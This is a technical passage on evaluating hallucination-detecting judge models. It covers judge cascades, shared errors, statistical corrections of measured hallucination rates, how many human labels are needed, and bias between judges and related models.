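1. Jev judges the claim and returns a probability for each verdict. The higher one is its confidence. If it gives "supported" 0.83 and "hallucinated" 0.17, its confidence is 0.83.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, Jev's verdict stands.
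3. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judges the claim without seeing Jev's verdict, and its own verdict is final.

Let $e$ be the share of cases passed on, $c$ the cheap judge's cost per case and $C$ the large judge's. The average cost is about $c + eC$, or somewhat more if the difficult cases are longer. The cascade differs from the large judge only on the cases it keeps, so its advantage in accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,(a_{\text{kept}} - b_{\text{kept}})$$

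where $a_{\text{kept}}$ and $b_{\text{kept}}$ are the cheap and large judges' accuracies on those cases. Li and colleagues pooled 4,850 cases, including the HaluEval answers. At a threshold of 0.9, the cascade passed on 23% of them. Jev was right on 94.7% of the cases it kept, where GPT-6 Astra would have been right on 94.4%. The cascade's advantage was therefore 0.77 × 0.3, or about 0.2 points, at a third of the cost. On the cases passed on, GPT-6 Astra scored 75.0% and Jev 67.7%.

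A developer needs labelled examples to set the threshold, and a small sample can mislead. Li and colleagues take about 100 cases and give each a value $d$, which is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the large judge is right, and 0 otherwise. They choose the lowest threshold for which

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \geq -0.02$$

where $\bar d$ is the average, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of cases. This allows for bad luck in the sample. In one set of 100 cases, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, but the loss could plausibly have been 4.3, so the rule chose 0.95 instead.

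The table compares several cascades with the large judge alone. Cost is relative to using the large judge for everything.

| Cascade and test | Passed on | Cascade | Large judge alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, then GPT-6 Astra: HaluEval | 17% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 20% |
| Jev, then GPT-6 Astra: LLM-AggreFact, 495 claims | About 32% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 33% |
| Jev, then GPT-6 Astra: 570 hard answer pairs | 74% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |
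| Decider, then Jev: RAGTruth | 23% | 84.2% | 82.7% (gpt-6-sol) | 1.3% |

The first row comes from trying thresholds after the results were known. The third row is a live test with thresholds fixed in advance, on questions where Jev alone scored only 76.1%. The cascade kept GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by sending it most of the cases, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

The cascade in the last row combines two inexpensive judges. Liu and colleagues sent the Decider's least confident verdicts to Jev, which flags responses more readily. With deferral rates chosen on separate data, balanced accuracy was 1.6 points higher than with the Decider alone. The cascade's lead over gpt-6-sol was similar but could be due to chance. Lowering the Decider's threshold for flagging might achieve some of the same gain without a second judge. Cascades of decision models did not help with self-contradictions and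 hardly helped with broken instructions.

### When both judges are wrong

A cascade can't correct an error that both judges make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) argues that such errors are common. It compared Jev and the Decider with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgements of essays, conversations and other responses. The language models still cost 16 to 357 times as much. They repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. They repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors. Even with the best threshold, chosen in hindsight, no cascade with these models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. Using more expensive models as the second judge did not raise this maximum gain.

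On LLM-AggreFact, Do Rosario and Atef also found that Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as if their errors were independent. Jev's confidence was of little use for deciding which claims to send to GPT-6 Astra, since sending the same share at random worked just as well. The cascade would cost two thirds less than GPT-6 Astra alone, but it accepted 19% of unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra.

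The objection is weaker for factuality than these figures suggest. Many of Rao and Callison-Burch's criteria were quality ratings, where the judges may simply have used the scale differently from the human raters. Wrong labels also make judges appear to share errors, as in the 24 HaluEval cases that Li and colleagues corrected. On RAGTruth, the Decider and gpt-6-sol were both wrong on only 4% of responses, not far above the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. They shared few errors because most of the Decider's were misses, while most of gpt-6-sol's were false alarms.

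A small judge may be harder to use as the first stage of a cascade. In Subramanian's tests, confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.90 for Jev and the Decider, but only 0.63 to 0.81 for the 4-billion-parameter Kev. A cascade that starts with Kev would probably have to pass more cases to the next stage to reach the same accuracy, which would reduce the saving.

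## How a judge's errors distort the evaluation of a model

Developers often use a factuality judge to evaluate a whole model. They run the model on a few thousand inputs and have the judge check every response. The share of responses it flags is reported as the model's hallucination rate, and developers rank models by this rate. The judge's misses lower the measured rate and its false alarms raise it, but the two are rarely equal in number, so they don't cancel out.

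### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let $h$ be the true share of responses that contain a hallucination, $m$ the judge's miss rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share $1-m$ of the hallucinated responses and a share $f$ of the clean ones, so the measured rate is

$$p = h(1-m) + (1-h)f$$

Suppose a model hallucinates in 10% of its responses. The RAGTruth test by Liu and colleagues gave miss and false-alarm rates of 31.5% and 3.2% for the Perplexity Decider, and 5.9% and 28.8% for gpt-6-sol. With those rates, the two judges would measure

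$$p_{\text{Decider}} = 0.10 \times 0.685 + 0.90 \times 0.032 = 9.7\%$$

$$p_{\text{gpt-6-sol}} = 0.10 \times 0.941 + 0.90 \times 0.288 = 35.3\%$$

Both judges have a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. The Decider gets close to the truth by luck, because in 1,000 responses its 32 misses and 29 false alarms nearly cancel out. For gpt-6-sol, the figures are 6 and 259. At other true rates, the Decider is further off:

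| True rate | Decider | Jev | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5% | 15.7% | 30.1% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 35.3% |
| 20% | 16.3% | 27.4% | 41.9% |
| 30% | 22.8% | 33.9% | 48.4% |

Rearranging the formula shows what balanced accuracy does determine:

$$p = f + h(1-m-f)$$

The factor $1-m-f$, called Youden's index or $J$, is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is 0.653 for both the Decider and gpt-6-sol, so a ten-point difference between two models shrinks to about 6.5 points with either judge. A judge whose error rates were the same for every model would still rank the models correctly, given enough responses.

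Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The measured rate equals the true rate $h$ only when $h = f/(m+f)$, which is about 9% for the Decider and 83% for gpt-6-sol.

Changing the judge's prompt can change the result as much as changing the judge. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven prompts for checking long responses against a document. With one prompt, GPT-4o missed 18% of the unsupported responses and wrongly flagged 39% of the supported ones. With another, it missed 98% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. If 10% of responses were actually unsupported, the judge would report 43.5% with the first prompt and 1.5% with the second. The miss rates come from only a few dozen unsupported responses, but the difference between them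 is far too large to be chance.

The leaderboard uses the best prompt for each of three judges and averages their scores. With the published error rates, the three judges would score the same model at 9.1%, 15.7% and 22.2%, an average of 15.7%. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one judge, but it doesn't remove the bias.

### Correcting the measured rate

A user who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

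$$\hat h = \frac{p - f}{1 - m - f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. In the example, it recovers the true rate from both measurements:

$$\frac{0.0973 - 0.032}{0.653} = \frac{0.3533 - 0.288}{0.653} = 10\%$$

In practice, the user has to estimate $m$ and $f$ from responses that people have labelled, and the errors in those estimates carry over to the result. With $n$ judged responses, $n_1$ human-labelled hallucinated ones and $n_0$ human-labelled clean ones, the variance that Lee and colleagues give becomes

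$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat h) \approx \frac{1}{(1-m-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + h^2\,\frac{m(1-m)}{n_1} + (1-h)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}\right]$$

Dividing by $(1-m-f)^2$ increases the error from every source. The next table uses 2,000 judged responses, with 100 labels of each kind. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Decider | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 9.7% ± 1.3 | 35.3% ± 2.1 |
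| Corrected rate | 10.0% ± 5.3 | 10.0% ± 12.7 |

The intervals in the first row are misleadingly narrow because they account for the choice of responses but not for the judge's mistakes. The second row shows that frequent false alarms are a problem when hallucinations are rare, because most responses are then clean and a small error in $f$ affects nearly all of them. Judging more responses hardly helps, since the Decider's interval would still be ±5.0 points even with an unlimited number.

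The correction can be useless when it relies on very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one false-alarm rate was based on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it came out below zero. The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing, because no formula can recover the true rate from a measured rate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that missed most errors and produced such a rate.

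Wrong human labels distort the correction too. Any hallucinations that the RAGTruth annotators overlooked would make gpt-6-sol's estimated $f$ too high.

Human labels alone may give a more precise estimate. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses from this model and the user ignored the judge, the interval would be ±4.2 points, narrower than either corrected one. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the same number of human labels alone. A judge whose two error rates are equal needs a balanced accuracy above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the responses are faulty. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

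The correction is attractive because a user might estimate $m$ and $f$ once and reuse them for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new model hallucinates much more or much less often, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Error rates that change with the model

That condition often fails, because models make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a second model hallucinates in 14% of its responses, and the Decider misses 50% of them instead of 31.5%. Its measured rate is

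$$0.14 \times 0.50 + 0.86 \times 0.032 = 9.8\%$$

Both models measured 9.7%, so the measurements hide a real difference of four points. Correcting the second model's result with the judge's error rates for the first model still hides it, because both corrected results are 10.0%.

The example is realistic because the Decider misses a far larger share of responses with only one error than of those with more. It would therefore overrate a model whose faulty responses usually contain a single error.

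Let $m_2$ and $f_2$ be the judge's real error rates on the second model, and $h_2$ that model's true rate. The corrected rate is then wrong by

$$\frac{(1-h_2)(f_2 - f) - h_2(m_2 - m)}{1-m-f}$$

In the example, the extra 18.5 points of misses lower the second model's rate by four points. A rise of only three points in the false-alarm rate would raise the second model's rate by the same amount. So a user comparing models with low hallucination rates should check especially carefully whether the judge flags clean responses from one model more often than from another.

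Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case with real models. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to difficult multiple-choice questions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. One judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead based on Mistral Large's verdicts.

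| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the result worse, and its interval still excluded the true value. A judge that can read the source document should seldom be this inaccurate, so this case illustrates the risk of using a weak judge more than it predicts what will happen in factuality evaluation. But the shared correction also failed in mathematics, where it gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points even though the judges were better and the two models were almost equally accurate.

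Prediction-powered inference, the last method in the table, needs labelled responses from each model under evaluation. It starts with the hallucination rate in the labelled sample, $\bar h$, and adjusts it for an unusual sample:

$$\hat h = \bar h + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Suppose people find hallucinations in 12% of 200 labelled responses. The judge flags 11.5% of the same responses but only 9.7% of all the model's responses, so the labelled sample probably has a higher share of hallucinations than the full set. The correction multiplies this 1.8-point gap by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the human figure. The weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, and is about 0.67 for the Decider at a true rate of 10%. The estimate is therefore 12 − 0.67 × 1.8, or 10.8%. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ falls towards zero,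 so the estimate relies on the human labels alone and avoids division by a number close to zero.

Fiedler recommends comparing $J$ between models before applying the same correction to both. But a judge could have the same $J$ on two models and make very different errors on each, just as the Decider and gpt-6-sol have the same $J$ but very different errors. The user should therefore compare misses and false alarms separately.

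*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges using their own answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same provider, and understated that of stronger ones. When the judge's answer is wrong, it marks a weaker model correct for making the same mistake and a stronger model wrong for answering correctly.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge's errors can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions, and every model answers correctly whenever the judge would. The models then differ only on questions that the judge gets wrong, so each additional right answer lowers a model's score. This is mainly a danger for judges that must rely on stored knowledge, because a judge with a source document can recognise a correct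 claim that it couldn't have produced itself.

### Why a judge may save at most half the labels

Separate corrections need human labels for each model, so a judge's value depends on how many labels it saves. Dorner and colleagues found a limit that no unbiased method can exceed under these assumptions:

- Every response is either right or wrong, and the judge's verdict is also one of two values.
- People label a random sample of the responses, while the judge can rule on as many as the user likes.
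- The method knows nothing in advance about the judge's errors on this model.
- The judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates.

Under these conditions, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed for a given precision.

If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, at least half of its warnings are false alarms. For example, if the model hallucinates in 100 of 1,000 responses, such a judge makes at least 100 mistakes. If it catches 60 of the hallucinations, it misses 40, so at least 60 of its mistakes must be false alarms. However many hallucinations it catches, it raises at least as many false alarms.

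The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance that people still have to resolve. Without a judge, this is $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the share of hallucinations among all responses. For $h = 0.1$, that is 0.09. With a judge, the variance is $x(1-x)$ within each group, flagged or passed, where $x$ is the group's share of hallucinations. In both groups $x$ is at most one half, so $x(1-x)$ is at least $x/2$, which averages to $h/2$ over all responses. The judge therefore cuts the variance from 0.09 to 0.05 at best, saving at most 44% of the labels. Since $h/2$ is at least half of $h(1-h)$ for any $h$, the saving cannot exceed 50%.

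The exact saving, with unlimited verdicts, is the squared correlation between verdicts and labels:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{h(1-h)(1-m-f)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to the RAGTruth error rates, again for a model that hallucinates in 10% of its responses.

| Judge | Judge's mistakes per 1,000 responses | Does the theorem apply? | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 60 | No | 44% |
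| Jev | 150 | Yes | 23% |
| gpt-6-sol | 265 | Yes | 17% |

In experiments with exam questions and chat replies, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge saved more than half of the ground-truth labels only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, which is encouraging for decision models. But when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5, the saving stayed below half.

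Whether the theorem applies to a judge with a source document depends on the error rates. Dorner and colleagues were considering tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. They make exceptions for tasks that are much easier to judge than to do and for tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Checking claims against a document may fit both. The Decider makes 60 mistakes for every 100 the model makes, so the theorem's limit of one half on the saving in labels does not apply. A weaker version of the theorem allows a saving of up to 70%, but the actual saving is only 44%.

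The document helps less as models improve. If a model's true hallucination rate falls below about 4.5%, the Decider makes more mistakes than the model does, and the theorem applies again. At a rate of 2%, the Decider saves only 19% of the labels. A judge for a model that rarely hallucinates needs an extremely low false-alarm rate.

### Judges related to the models they evaluate

A judge's errors could also depend on which models produced its training data. For example, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was trained on data from a Llama model, so it might be more lenient towards Llama's responses than towards others.

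In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in general chat. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then used SFT to train a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these students against one another. The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that rate and another judge's rate for the same student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives it 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above the average.

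For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were older related models. Training the student by DPO instead of SFT lowered it to 5.2%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers. In a separate test, rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, so style probably explains much of the effect.

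In that study, the teacher judged its own student. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines a case closer to that of a small factuality judge, a 7-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgements. This judge ranked GPT-4's answers too highly, even when its training set included only examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same answer. The written feedback must therefore carry some of the bias, which is a concern for judges trained on a teacher's rationales.

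None of this shows that a trained judge favours its teacher's relatives when it decides whether a document supports a claim. The closest evidence is about large judges rating their own responses. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average for grounding in a document. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second for faithfulness, while the other two judges ranked it first.

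Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, so the effect on factuality verdicts may well be smaller than in chat. But a student can also learn to miss the errors its teacher misses. If the teacher tends to overlook a certain kind of unsupported detail, models related to it may tend to write that kind of detail, and the judge would miss it for a reason unrelated to style.

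A proper test would compare judges with different teachers on the same human-labelled responses. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows why the responses have to be the same. In the study, four families of open models judged pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own answers. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi hardly biased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. All four favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, when the study compared different judges on the same family's answers. For factuality, the test should compare miss rates and false-alarm rates separately.

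### How many labels a user needs

Published error rates describe a judge on someone else's documents, so a user needs labels for the responses of the model under evaluation. The number depends on the precision required. For a 95% interval of $\pm w$, prediction-powered inference needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\; h(1-h)(1-\rho^2)}{w^2}$$

labels on randomly chosen responses, provided that the judge rules on many more. If the expected rate is 10% and the user wants to know it to within 3 points, people alone would have to label $1.96^2 \times 0.09 / 0.03^2$, or about 385 responses. The Decider's $\rho^2$ of 0.437 reduces this to 217, and gpt-6-sol's 0.168 reduces it to 320. An interval of ±2 points takes 2.25 times as many.

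The user won't know $\rho^2$ beforehand but can estimate it from about the first 100 labels. Of 217 labeled responses, only about 22 will be hallucinated. That is enough to estimate the model's hallucination rate, but it leaves the judge's miss rate uncertain by almost 20 percentage points either way. This is too imprecise to justify reusing the correction for another model.

Comparing models takes more labels. To tell the 10% model from the 14% model in the earlier example, the user might aim for a margin of error of ±2 points on each, which gives a margin of ±2.8 points on the difference. With the Decider, this takes about 1,300 labels: 490 for the first model and 810 for the second, whose errors the judge misses more often. Without a judge, it would take about 2,020.
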